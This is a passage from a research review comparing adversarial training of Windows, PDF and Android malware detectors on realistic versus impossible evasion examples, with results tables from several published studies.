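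The researchers took some of those constraints from Microsoft's description of the Windows program format, which shows what features an attacker can't change. They worked out others from real program files and from AIMED's output. One constraint concerns the functions that a program imports from Windows. Thousands of yes-or-no features each record whether the program imports a particular function, and another gives the total number of imports, so the number of "yes" features can't exceed that total.

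They also ran MoEvA2 with the constraints switched off. PGD was the third unrealistic attack.

### The result

The detector was a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote on each file. It used 24,222 features, all extracted without running the file. The dataset had 17,584 files, half of them malicious. Half of the harmless files were packed, meaning their code was compressed or encrypted until the program started. Malware is often packed too, and a detector trained on data with few harmless packed files may learn to treat packing itself as a sign of malware.

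All four attacks started from the same 1,500 malicious files. The researchers retrained the forest once on each attack's output and then tested it against AIMED. The table gives percentages.

| Training | Training examples that met the constraints | Accuracy on unaltered files | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 90.60 | 76.25 |
| PGD | 0 | 90.60 | 76.83 |
| MoEvA2 without constraints | 2 | 90.71 | 75.35 |
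| MoEvA2 | 100 | 90.60 | 75.75 |
| AIMED | 100 | 91.20 | 95.24 |

Training on the impossible examples raised or lowered robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. The test used about 1,070 malicious files, so even the largest difference was about ten files and could easily be chance. Increasing the number of impossible examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. By contrast, training on AIMED's examples cut the share of successful attacks from 23.75% to 4.76%.

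The two MoEvA2 rows are the study's closest thing to a controlled test of constraints, because both versions used the same search on the same files. Adding the constraints raised the share of examples that met them from 2% to 100%, but raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the constraints brought no measurable protection here. An example can meet the written constraints and still be unrealistic.

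That leaves open whether realism is what MoEvA2's examples lacked. AIMED's examples differed from them in several other ways.

### What else was different about AIMED's examples

PGD needs gradients, which a random forest doesn't have, so Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a neural network on the same files, ran PGD against it, and retrained the forest on the resulting examples. The two models had the same AUC, but they may have had different weaknesses, and the study doesn't report how many of the PGD examples fooled the forest. If the forest already recognized most of them as malware, retraining on them would have changed little. This can't explain why MoEvA2 failed, though, because a genetic search can attack a forest directly.

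All three unrealistic attacks also made far smaller changes than AIMED. Raising PGD's perturbation budget above 0.1 did not move its examples any further from the originals. Small changes are especially unlikely to help a forest. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so a change that crosses no threshold leaves the forest's output unchanged, and retraining on such an example is much like retraining on the original file again.

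The attacks also changed different features. PGD changed nearly all of them, while both versions of MoEvA2 changed only those that record how often each byte value occurs. AIMED changed byte frequencies too, along with many features for imported functions. A forest trained to resist small shifts in byte frequencies would still have been vulnerable to changes in the imports. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that MoEvA2 changed only byte frequencies because the constraints on them are easy to satisfy. But the version without constraints also changed only those features, so the constraints can't be the whole reason.

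The researchers tested the AIMED-trained forest only against AIMED, which left a consistent trace, with 266 features changed in every example. The forest may have learned to recognize that trace. If so, it would catch files modified by AIMED but do little against a different tool. The Windows experiment had no second realistic attack, as the text experiment did with PWWS, so nobody knows how much of the 19-point gain would remain against a different attack.

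Finally, retraining happened only once. This was true of all four sets of examples, so it doesn't explain why AIMED's worked better, but it limits what we can conclude about full adversarial training from the others' failure.

The experiment therefore shows that retraining once on examples with small, impossible changes, some of them computed on a different model, did not help. It is weak evidence about larger impossible changes computed repeatedly against the model being protected. Two studies of another kind of detector provide better evidence about those.

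### Hardening a detector that reads raw bytes

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues hardened MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's bytes directly rather than a list of summary features. Whatever an attacker writes into the file therefore becomes part of the model's input. MalConv's gradients also show which byte changes would mislead it.

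The researchers used three attacks that keep a program working:

- IPR replaces instructions with equivalent ones.
- Disp moves pieces of code to another place in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing.
- Kreuk, named after the lead author of the paper that introduced it, adds bytes to the end of the file.

All three attacks use MalConv's gradients to choose their changes. During training, over 140 parallel processes kept making new examples against the latest version of the network, so this was adversarial training in the full sense. In testing, each attack ran for up to 200 passes over each of 100 malicious files, with full knowledge of the hardened model. An attack succeeded if it lowered the file's score below the threshold at which the detector wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand.

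Adversarial training worked well against the same attack used in training. At best, it cut the success rate of the Disp attack from 90% to 5%, of IPR from 26% to 6%, and of Kreuk from 84% to 30%.

They also trained the detector on working programs with random changes of the same three types. These examples are just as realistic but weren't chosen to fool the detector. Training on random Disp changes lowered the Disp attack's success rate from 90% to 78%, while training on a similar number of guided ones lowered it to 13%. Training with random bytes at the end of the file lowered the Kreuk attack's success rate from 84% to 79%, and random IPR changes had no effect. As with patches for object detectors and generated prompts for language models, realistic examples gave little protection when they didn't exploit the model's weaknesses.

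However, the guided examples didn't need to be especially strong. When the model was trained on Disp examples made in a single pass, Disp attacks with 200 passes succeeded 30% of the time. Training on ten-pass examples lowered this to 9%. Training on files that had grown by 1% also protected against Disp and Kreuk attacks that added 5%.

Training against one attack partly protected against others. Disp training lowered IPR's average success rate from 26% to 15% and Kreuk's from 84% to 65%. Kreuk training lowered IPR's rate to 16%. IPR training did little against the other two, although its best version lowered Disp's rate from 90% to 76%. Lucas and colleagues suggest that Disp and Kreuk training help against each other because both attacks insert runs of bytes chosen to mislead the network.

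A model trained on all three attacks also did better against unfamiliar changes, such as renaming a file's sections or adding new ones. Its robust accuracy against them averaged 49%, compared with 23% for the original model. The AIMED-trained forest also needed to be tested against unfamiliar changes.

### Broken programs that did protect

If the network only has to learn to resist misleading runs of bytes, the file around them may not have to work. Lucas and colleagues tested this with a method they call Greedy. It finds the bytes that most influence the network's output, up to 1% of the file, and overwrites them with the most misleading values it can find. It does this without regard to what the bytes do, so the result is no longer a valid program.

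Greedy training lowered the success rate of Disp by 26 points, IPR by 16 and Kreuk by 36, although the network had not trained on any of these attacks. Matched training lowered Disp's success rate by much more. But after greedy training, the detector caught only 86% of unaltered malware, down from 96%. With larger budgets, it missed so much unaltered malware that the attacks became more successful than before.

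The same group (Lucas, Lin and colleagues) then improved the method in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024). They introduced GreedyBlock, which imitates Disp and Kreuk by writing the misleading bytes in one to five continuous blocks. It alters one file per training batch instead of half the batch, so the network trains on more ordinary files. They also added dropout, which sets random inputs and internal values to zero during training and makes the network less likely to rely on a few bytes.

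The table gives each attack's success rate, in percent, against the most robust model from each kind of training. The Disp and Kreuk attacks could increase a file's size by up to 5%, the largest budget tested. The last column is the share of unaltered malware that the detector caught.

| Training | IPR | Disp | Kreuk | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26 | 99 | 95 | 96 |
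| IPR | 7 | 88 | 94 | 96 |
| Disp | 13 | 11 | 71 | 93 |
| Kreuk | 19 | 80 | 50 | 87 |
| All three | 13 | 21 | 33 | 91 |
| Greedy (broken programs) | 30 | 79 | 70 | 76 |
| GreedyBlock (broken programs) | 10 | 16 | 17 | 96 |

No attack succeeded against the GreedyBlock model more than 17% of the time. The best model trained on working malware was the one trained on all three attacks. The strongest attack succeeded against it 33% of the time, and it caught less of the ordinary malware than the GreedyBlock model did. The GreedyBlock model trained on none of the test attacks, so familiarity with them can't explain its result, though its designers knew which attacks they wanted it to resist. The GreedyBlock model also needed much less computation.

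The comparison favours GreedyBlock in two ways. The researchers trained 375 GreedyBlock versions with different settings, attacked each one, and picked the best by its score on the same 100 malicious files that appear in the table. They chose the models trained on working malware from only a few dozen versions. Some of GreedyBlock's lead over those models may be luck in the selection, but luck is very unlikely to explain the drop in Disp's success rate from 99% to 16%. The settings matter a great deal, since about a third of the 375 versions caught less than 80% of ordinary malware.

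The other advantage is dropout, which the models trained on working malware didn't have. The table doesn't separate its effect from that of the broken programs, and adding dropout to a model trained on all three attacks might have closed the gap. Training on broken programs with dropout beat everything the group had achieved with working programs, but this doesn't show that broken programs are better training material.

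This contradicts any general claim that impossible examples are useless for Windows malware. Unlike the forest's PGD examples, GreedyBlock's examples exploited weaknesses of the network being trained, changed along with it, and contained large, local changes similar in form to those of the real attacks. Lucas and colleagues had already concluded in 2023 that similarity of approach matters more than using the most effective version of an attack.

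### PGD against MalGuise

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026), the most recent Windows comparison, again found no benefit from PGD. The study tested AdvDA, a detector that developers update every month because malware keeps changing. AdvDA turns each program file into a picture and classifies it with ResNet-18, a neural network designed for photographs. Each update combines older labelled files with 500 recent ones. The researchers tested each updated detector on the following month's malware, for five months in 2024.

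The realistic attack was MalGuise, which reroutes some of a program's function calls through a new section of the file. Instructions that do nothing run there, and the program then continues as before. A tree search tries different calls and keeps the changes that lower the detector's score the most. MalGuise uses only that score and has no access to the detector's network.

The unrealistic attack used PGD to change each pixel of the picture by up to 2 or 8 shades. Shifting every pixel would mean altering bytes throughout the file, which would probably break any program.

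Both kinds of training fine-tuned the finished AdvDA model. The researchers generated new PGD examples throughout training, but made all the MalGuise files in advance by attacking the undefended model. The table gives average attack success rates and the share of unaltered malware caught, all in percent. The PGD rows are for the version that was generally most robust to PGD.

| Training | PGD, 8 shades | MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught |
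|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
| PGD, 2 shades | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 |
| PGD, 8 shades | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 |
| MalGuise, recent files only | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| MalGuise, older and recent files | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

Training on one attack didn't protect against the other. MalGuise succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time against the six PGD-trained models in the study, about as often as against the undefended model. PGD succeeded every time against the MalGuise-trained models. Only the failure against MalGuise matters to a defender, because an attacker has to deliver a working program and can't submit a picture with shifted pixels.

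This PGD training avoided two of the weaknesses in the forest experiment, because PGD attacked the same network that the researchers were hardening and made new examples as the network changed. The model trained with 8 shades also stopped most PGD attacks at that strength, so something else must explain why the training didn't help against MalGuise. Li and colleagues point to the form of the changes. PGD shifts every pixel a little, whereas MalGuise changes only a few places in the file. Noise training had failed against stickers on road signs in much the same way. GreedyBlock concentrates its changes in a few places, though its examples are no more realistic than PGD's.

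The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because MalGuise was a weak attack on this detector even without any defence. It succeeded only 12.9% of the time, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points across months. That variation could easily hide a modest benefit from PGD training. To compare the models fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that all nine models detected, which left as few as 54 files in one test and favoured those that were easiest to recognize. Against a MalConv model, the same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Li and colleagues think that ResNet-18 largely ignores small local changes, so a detector like MalConv would be a better test of whether PGD training helps.

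As with AIMED training, the researchers tested MalGuise training against no other realistic attack. The last MalGuise row also shows that training on realistic examples can do serious damage. Disguising the older malware as well as the recent files lowered MalGuise's success rate by another 1.9 points, but the detector then caught less than half as much ordinary malware. Realism may not be the cause, because the disguised files replaced the clean versions of the older malware in the training data. Keeping both versions might have avoided much of the loss.

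## PDF malware: abstract attacks tied to what the malware needs

Tong and colleagues tested whether training PDF malware detectors on unrealistic examples protects them against real attacks, in a study first posted in 2017 and published at USENIX Security in 2019. Training on impossible examples fully protected one detector and partly protected two others. Keeping a handful of features fixed in those examples gave the other two most of the protection they lacked. The resulting detectors also withstood attacks that defeated detectors trained on working malware.

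### Four detectors and a genetic search

A PDF file consists mainly of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, that refer to one another. Following the references from the root object gives a tree in which each object has a path. For example, the path /OpenAction/JS leads to JavaScript code that runs when someone opens the file. PDF malware often uses such code to exploit a flaw in the program that displays the file.

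Two of the detectors use only this structure. SL2013 checks whether a file contains each of 6,087 common paths, so its features are all ones and zeros. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths that mean the same thing and has 961 features. The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which uses content and metadata, such as the file's size, its author's name and how often certain keywords occur. The real-valued version has 135 numeric features, while the binary version records only whether each of them is zero. All four detectors are support vector machines, classifiers trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between two classes.

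*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) introduced EvadeML, the main realistic attack. Like AIMED for Windows programs, it is a genetic search that edits the malicious file itself and needs only the detector's scores. It randomly deletes, inserts and swaps objects, taking new ones from harmless PDFs, and keeps only variants that still behave maliciously in a sandbox.

Xu and colleagues found an evasive version of each of the 500 malicious files they tried, both for PDFRate and for the detector that Tong and colleagues call SL2013. When Tong and colleagues repeated the attack on SL2013, it failed on 16% of files. They traced the difference to a bug that made the original code compute the wrong feature vectors.

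### The abstract attack and the retraining loop

The unrealistic attack changes the feature vector directly. It starts from the vector $x_M$ of a malicious file and looks for a vector $x$ that solves

$$\text{minimize } f(x) + \lambda \, c(x_M, x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the detector's score, which is higher for files that look more malicious, and $c$ is the squared distance between the two vectors. For features that are ones and zeros, $c$ is the number of features that the attack has flipped, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each flip. The attack has no fixed perturbation budget, and it doesn't stop once it has fooled the detector. It keeps lowering the score as long as the reduction outweighs the penalty. It picks a feature at random, sets it to the best value, and moves to another until no single change helps, then repeats the search from several random starting points.

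Tong and colleagues used their iterative retraining with both attacks, making new examples against the latest detector in every round. For retraining with EvadeML, they started from only 40 malicious files because the sandbox makes the attack slow. They then ran EvadeML from scratch against every hardened detector, starting from 100 malicious files kept out of training. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, so each percentage point is one file.

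| Detector | Undefended | Trained on the abstract attack | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| PDFRate, real-valued | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| PDFRate, binary | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For the two structural detectors, training on impossible examples produced 58% and 71% of the gain from training on realistic ones. For the real-valued PDFRate, it produced the full gain, and its four-file lead over EvadeML training is too small to mean much. Binary PDFRate resisted EvadeML even without hardening, which surprised Tong and colleagues, so testing it against EvadeML can't show whether either kind of training improved it.

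Tong and colleagues conclude that the choice of features matters a great deal, but they don't establish why PDFRate benefited more. The number of features may be part of the reason. The fewer features a detector had, the larger the share it gained, perhaps because fewer features give an abstract attack fewer irrelevant directions to explore. But there were only three detectors, and they also differed in what their features measure, so the comparison can't settle whether the number of features made the difference.

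The number of training rounds also mattered. SL2013 needed ten rounds of EvadeML training. EvadeML still produced many new evasions after the first few rounds and began to fail noticeably only after the sixth. This is another reason to be cautious about experiments that retrain a detector only once, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did with their Windows random forest.

### Features that the malware can't give up

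The abstract attack treats every feature as equally easy to change. If deleting the path to the malicious script lowers the detector's maliciousness score, the attack deletes it, even though the file would then be harmless. Training on the resulting feature vector teaches the detector to label a file malicious after the part that made it malicious is gone.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, measured how often this kind of attack breaks the malware. They ran an unlimited gradient attack on several neural networks that read Hidost's features, and on average the networks correctly classified 0.62% of the altered vectors. When the researchers built real PDFs from those vectors, robust accuracy rose to 94.25%, because the attack had often broken the malware. Another attack, on detectors made of decision trees, succeeded on every vector, but none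 of the resulting PDFs was still malicious because the attack had deleted the exploit.

Tong and colleagues' remedy was to identify what the malware needs and forbid the abstract attack to touch it. They call a feature conserved if an attacker can't change it on its own without breaking the malware. They find conserved features automatically:

1. Delete one object at a time from a malicious PDF and run the result in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour survives, the object's path is not conserved.
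2. Replace each remaining object with one from a harmless PDF. If the malicious behaviour survives that, the path is not conserved either.
3. Combine the lists from many malicious files. Drop a path if at least three times as many files can do without it as need it.

This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for binary PDFRate. Most of the SL2013 features relate to scripts and what triggers them, such as /OpenAction/JS, but /Pages is also included because the embedded script can fail without it. The method doesn't cover the real-valued PDFRate because it is unclear what it would mean to conserve a number such as a file's size.

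With $S$ for the set of conserved features, the abstract attack becomes

$$\text{minimize } f(x) + \lambda \, c(x_M, x) \quad \text{such that } x_i = x_{M,i} \text{ for every } i \in S$$

The attack is otherwise unchanged, and its examples are still mostly unrealistic. It can flip any of SL2013's other 6,079 features independently, so it can produce a vector that no PDF has, in which an object is present but its parent object is missing.

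Even so, this small change raised robust accuracy against EvadeML from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. Hidost matched its EvadeML-trained version, and SL2013 came within nine files of its own.

To test whether an expert could have written the list by hand, Tong and colleagues fixed only the features that mention JavaScript, the ones they thought an expert would naturally choose. These were four of SL2013's eight conserved features and four of Hidost's seven. SL2013 then reached 100%, better than with the full list, but Hidost reached only 53%, worse than with no features fixed. The features left off Hidost's list were /Names, /OpenAction and /Pages. Leaving out three or four features had large effects in opposite directions, so it is hard to predict how well a new list would work. Tong and colleagues also call their evidence on this point mixed.

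Ordinary statistics don't find conserved features either. When the researchers used a simpler classifier to select the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved, and the resulting classifier was easy to evade. It had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved ones. The features that best separate existing malware from harmless files often reflect things attackers didn't bother to do. For instance, many malicious PDFs have no author's name, but attackers could easily add one.

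A detector could also use only the conserved features. Tong and colleagues built one for SL2013, and EvadeML never evaded it, but the detector missed too much malware when set to give few false alarms. An even cruder detector, which only checks whether a PDF contains JavaScript, was also robust to EvadeML, but it flagged 4% of harmless files and missed 14% of malicious ones. A detector can therefore easily score well against EvadeML if it is allowed to perform poorly on ordinary files.

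### Other attacks reverse the ranking

Training on EvadeML gave the best or nearly the best protection against EvadeML. Tong and colleagues then tested the same hardened detectors against attacks that none of them had trained on, and most of the detectors trained on EvadeML failed.

MalGAN trains a neural network to add features to malware until a detector classifies it as benign. In most tests, detectors trained on EvadeML caught none of MalGAN's output. All three detectors with binary features caught all of it when they were trained on the abstract attack with conserved features held fixed.

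Mimicry+ makes a malicious PDF resemble the harmless files that the detector rates least suspicious, and it works only on PDFRate. In a 2019 talk, Tong and colleagues reported that real-valued PDFRate had 6% robust accuracy against Mimicry+ when trained on EvadeML and 100% when trained on the abstract attack. The binary version scored 84% without training on the abstract attack and 100% with it.

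Reverse mimicry instead hides malicious code inside a harmless PDF. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector. Tong and colleagues tested the hardened detectors on 376 such files whose malicious behaviour they had confirmed in a sandbox. The table shows the percentage each detector caught.

| Detector | Trained on EvadeML | Trained on the abstract attack | Abstract attack, conserved features fixed |
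|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 25 | 69 | 89 |
| Hidost | 28 | 47 | 97 |
| PDFRate, real-valued | 32 | 100 | – |
| PDFRate, binary | 97 | 98 | 100 |

The middle column is the most relevant to whether training examples must be realistic. Its examples obeyed no domain constraints, yet training on them protected the structural detectors better than training on working malware did. Holding the conserved features fixed improved protection further.

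A final attack targeted PDFRate's conserved features by writing important keywords in a form that PDF readers can parse but PDFRate's feature extractor misses. A detector that used only the conserved features caught none of these attacks, and the real-valued PDFRate trained on EvadeML caught 30%. The binary PDFRate trained with conserved features fixed still caught 98%, even though the attack hid those features. Reverse mimicry evaded a Hidost detector that used only conserved features 21% of the time, but evaded the full detector only 3% of the time. Fixing the conserved features seems to have produced better training examples without making the finished detector depend on those features alone.

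So training on one realistic attack can protect against only a narrow range of attacks, as researchers later found for Android malware too. EvadeML saves sequences of edits that worked on one file and reuses them on others. Ten rounds starting from 40 files add at most 400 examples, and many of those may share the same few edits. SL2013 could have learned to recognize little beyond those edits. The abstract attack doesn't reuse saved edits and starts from random points, so its examples probably vary more.

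The abstract examples were probably more numerous as well. Tong and colleagues describe the limit of 40 starting files only for EvadeML, and the training data contained 5,586 malicious files. If the abstract attack started from all of them, some of its broader protection may come from the number of examples. A defender would still get that benefit, but it would come from abstract examples being easier to produce, since they need no sandbox, rather than from their lack of realism.

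The MalGAN result also deserves less weight than the others. Tong and colleagues didn't turn its vectors into PDF files. They count it as realistic because it only adds features, and an attacker could add the matching objects to a file. But MalGAN flips features directly, as the abstract attack does, so detectors trained on the abstract attack had already been trained on somewhat similar changes. Reverse mimicry gives better evidence because its files were real and started out harmless. However, the published comparison leaves out the undefended structural detectors, so it doesn't show whether EvadeML training helped them a little or made them worse.

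### The price in false alarms

Tong and colleagues tested the hardened detectors on about 9,700 ordinary PDFs. All of them did well by AUC, with the lowest just under 99%. But AUC can hide false alarms, as it did for the botnet detectors, and a malware detector is useful only at thresholds that keep its false-positive rate (the share of harmless files it flags) very low.

At such strict thresholds, Hidost trained on EvadeML caught as much malware as the undefended version or slightly more, but Hidost trained on the abstract attack caught far less when the false-positive rate had to stay below 1%. The real-valued PDFRate had the same problem below about 1.5%, so its perfect robustness came with lower detection at those rates. With SL2013, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.005, which lets the attack change more features, made the detector slightly more robust but clearly worse on ordinary files.

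Holding the conserved features fixed recovered most of this loss. AUC returned to above 99.9% for SL2013 and binary PDFRate and to about 99.8% for Hidost, though Hidost still did somewhat worse than the EvadeML-trained version at the strictest thresholds. This fits the idea that some of the unconstrained examples were, in effect, harmless files labeled as malicious.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one file format and one method of hardening, iterative retraining. They chose it because it was the only method that worked for all four detectors, but training designed for a particular type of model might do better. They also tried only one kind of abstract attack. They describe physical attacks on images as the counterpart of realistic malware. Two of the team, Tong and Vorobeychik, later tested physical attacks that used stickers and eyeglass frames.

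### Covering every edit, including the broken ones

Chen and colleagues cite the PDF study as evidence that robustness to impossible vectors carries over to real attacks, but they leave out that it carried over only partly for two structural detectors. Their own method applies the containment argument more literally, by trying to prove that a detector stays correct under every change in a set, including changes that break the file.

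Chen and colleagues define the set of attacks using the PDF's tree structure. Their feature space has 42 branches directly under the root, and the distance between two PDFs is the number of these branches that differ. Inserting a thousand harmless pages counts as one change because all the pages are in the same branch, whereas the usual distances would count it as a huge change. The branch for pages alone allows $2^{1195}$ feature vectors, many of which don't correspond to any working malware. Chen and colleagues accept this as long as the detector doesn't start to flag harmless files.

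No training could try all those vectors, so the researchers compute an upper bound on the network's loss over the whole set and train the network to lower that bound. They use the same kind of bound to prove, for individual files, that no change in the set can fool the detector. The table gives the percentage of malicious test files with such a proof. The second row is for a network trained on examples with whole branches inserted or deleted.

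| Training | Deletions in one branch | Insertions in one branch | Deletions in two branches | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.25 | 0 | 49.82 | 0.07 |
| Individual examples | 98.51 | 0 | 87.47 | 0.15 |
| Upper bound on the loss | 99.68 | 91.86 | 85.28 | 0.56 |

In the middle row, the example-trained network withstood a gradient attack on 84.6% of files when the attack could insert into one branch, yet Chen and colleagues could not prove any file safe against all such insertions. The bound is cautious, so a missing proof doesn't mean that a successful attack exists, but a stronger search might find one.

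The proofs offer no guarantee outside the set. An improved version of EvadeML that could edit any number of branches eventually got every malicious file past the detector in the last row, though it changed up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the undefended network. Reverse mimicry evaded both detectors every time. Chen and colleagues then trained a network against insertions in all 42 branches at once, as well as the one-branch changes. It caught 50.8% of the reverse-mimicry files, but its false-positive rate rose to 1.89%. A version of EvadeML with tactics designed for this network reduced its robust accuracy to 44% after three weeks, when the search stalled.

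### A retest on newer files

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both defences most directly, in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*. They rebuilt Tong and colleagues' conserved-feature detector and Chen and colleagues' provably trained one, using Hidost's features for both. On the dataset from the original studies, the conserved-feature detector caught 99.75% of malware but wrongly flagged 4.96% of harmless files. That is far too many for a mail filter, a problem that the AUC scores had mostly hidden.

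The conserved-feature detector wrongly flagged 12.59% of about 24,000 newer harmless files, and the provably trained detector wrongly flagged about 25%. These errors probably have causes besides hardening. Three of the researchers' own detectors, which had no adversarial training and had seen only the older files, wrongly flagged between 8.6% and 10.5% of the newer ones. Old training data may therefore explain much of the increase in the conserved-feature detector's false-positive rate.

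The rebuilt detectors also did worse against reverse mimicry, each catching somewhat more than half of the files, whereas the PDF study by Tong and colleagues reported 97% for Hidost with conserved features. The files and the details of the rebuilt detector differ, so this isn't an exact replication, but the original figure looks optimistic. Liu and colleagues also attacked the features directly. The conserved-feature detector kept 94% robust accuracy against a gradient attack and 71% against a genetic one. These attacks flip features without checking that any malware would still work, so some of the successful ones may be harmless.

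The best detector in the retest caught every reverse-mimicry file without adversarial training, and its false-positive rate on the older dataset was 0.07%. It uses a language model to interpret what each object does and a second network to trace the references between objects, so code hidden among harmless pages remains visible. Other versions of this design caught fewer than half of the files, and the successful version's language model had trained on text from many of the newer test files. Still, the result suggests that for PDFs, better features may protect more than any choice of training examples.

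## Android malware: a test across models, features and attacks

The cases so far differ in too many ways to say easily why impossible examples worked in one and failed in another. The botnet study adversarially trained a neural network, for instance, while the Windows study retrained a random forest once. In a single study, Bostani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors with a framework they call Rubik, varying the model, the features, the attack and the training settings. In some combinations, training on working malware gave almost no protection against a second realistic attack, while training on impossible examples gave considerable protection.

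### The detectors and the attacks

An Android app is a package that contains compiled code and a manifest, a file that declares things such as the permissions the app requests. The detectors in this study read both without running the app. Each feature is a yes-or-no value, such as whether the app requests a certain permission or calls a certain system function.

The researchers compared two feature sets. DREBIN has about 1.5 million features, of which they kept the 10,000 most distinctive. Any one app has few of these, so its vector is sparse (mostly zeros). RAMDA has only 379 features and gives a much denser vector.

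They combined each set with a neural network, a decision tree and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up the weights of the features present. Unlike the forest in the Windows study, all three were built to have gradients, so the researchers could use PGD to attack the model they were hardening. The apps came from two collections, DREBIN20 (about 150,000 apps) and APIGraph (about 323,000), and roughly a tenth of each was malware.

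Two of the four attacks are unrealistic and flip entries in the feature vector, up to a maximum number called the budget. PGD finds vectors that the detector misclassifies with high confidence, and a larger budget raises that confidence. JSMA, an older attack, also uses gradients, but the detector misclassifies its examples with less confidence, and a larger budget hardly changes that.

The two realistic attacks transplant pieces of code from harmless apps into the malicious one. Pierazzi and colleagues' PK-Greedy uses full knowledge of the detector to identify the features that count most toward a "harmless" classification, then adds code containing those features. EvadeDroid needs no knowledge of the detector's inner workings. It tries pieces of code, queries the detector and keeps the pieces that help the app evade detection.

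Some earlier attacks only added entries to the app's manifest, such as permissions that the app never uses. Bostani and colleagues don't count these attacks as realistic, because a defender can strip out those entries before classifying the app.

Building an altered app for every training example would have been too slow, so the researchers worked out in advance how each transplant changes the feature vector and then trained on the resulting vectors. Even so, realistic training was practical only on DREBIN20.

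### Correcting for what the undefended model could already do

To compare hardened detectors that started from different baselines, Bostani and colleagues subtract the undefended model's robust accuracy $R_v$ from the hardened model's $R_h$ and divide by the room for improvement:

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v} \times 100$$

In the Windows study, training on AIMED's examples raised the forest's robust accuracy from 76.25% to 95.24%. This 19-point gain is 80% of the possible gain, so it scores 80 on this measure. A detector that went from 0% to 19% would score only 19.

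The formula becomes unstable when the undefended model leaves little room for improvement. If that model already resists 95% of attacks, each extra percentage point counts as 20. Neither the formula nor robust accuracy accounts for false alarms.

### Realistic training that didn't carry over

The table shows how much robust accuracy, in percentage points, a neural network with DREBIN features gained from two kinds of training. Bostani and colleagues label the figures as gains, so the figures appear to exclude the undefended network's robust accuracy.

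| Training | Against PK-Greedy | Against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|
| PK-Greedy (realistic) | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| JSMA (unrealistic) | 59.3 | 48.4 |

The network trained on PK-Greedy beat the JSMA-trained network by only four points, even against PK-Greedy itself. The JSMA-trained network did far better against EvadeDroid, which neither network had seen in training. The PDF detectors trained on EvadeML had shown the same narrow protection.

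Training on realistic examples helped the other models with DREBIN features even less. The SVM became slightly more robust to whichever attack it had trained on, and the decision tree improved very little against either. With these features, even the neural network gained little robustness to EvadeDroid from training on EvadeDroid's own examples.

With RAMDA's 379 features, by contrast, EvadeDroid training protected both the neural network and the decision tree against both realistic attacks. An SVM trained on EvadeDroid gained 31.7 points against PK-Greedy, compared with 0.5 for an SVM using DREBIN features.

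The researchers think adversarial training can find more of a model's weak regions when there are fewer features to explore. They also suggest that EvadeDroid's blind search has an advantage over PK-Greedy in a small feature space, because PK-Greedy follows the model's weights and may keep returning to the same weaknesses. A small feature set may also help because two different pieces of transplanted code are more likely to look alike to a detector that uses only 379 features, so training on one would prepare it for the other.

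Using fewer features makes the detectors worse at identifying malware, though. Before any hardening, the neural network's F1 score was 88.9 with DREBIN's features and 82.8 with RAMDA's smaller set. For the SVM, the scores were 86.1 and 71.3.

In most settings, neural networks hardened with PGD resisted EvadeDroid, which has no access to the model, less well than they resisted PK-Greedy, which has full knowledge of it. An attacker with full knowledge is therefore not always the worst case. The strength of a realistic attack also depends on which edits it can make. A developer who tested only against PK-Greedy would often have overrated the defence.

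### The cost to ordinary detection

Bostani and colleagues also measured how hardening affected the detection of unaltered apps. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Features | Model | No defence | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Neural network | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| DREBIN | Linear SVM | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| DREBIN | Decision tree | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
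| RAMDA | Neural network | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| RAMDA | Linear SVM | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |
| RAMDA | Decision tree | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |

The neural networks lost at most 1.5 points, whichever attack they trained on. The linear SVM with RAMDA features lost almost 20 points when trained on PGD examples, but less than half a point when trained on PK-Greedy examples.

The researchers attribute this to some impossible examples lying among the vectors of harmless apps. Training the model to classify these examples as malicious makes the two classes overlap. A neural network can bend its boundary around them, but a linear model has to shift its whole boundary, so it misclassifies ordinary apps.

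That shift may also account for some of the SVM's apparent robustness. After PGD training with budgets of 50 to 60 flips, the RAMDA version had a robust accuracy of 75% to 78% against PK-Greedy. Its F1 score was 51.8 at a budget of 25 and 51.0 at 65, so it was probably about as low in between. If a detector catches every malicious app and still has an F1 score of 51, about two out of three of its alarms must be false. The study doesn't break down the errors, so some of these detectors may seem robust only because they flag so many apps as malicious.

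The good clean scores after realistic training also require caution, because a model that training hardly changes will lose little clean performance. With DREBIN features, the SVM trained on PK-Greedy kept almost all its clean performance but gained little robustness.

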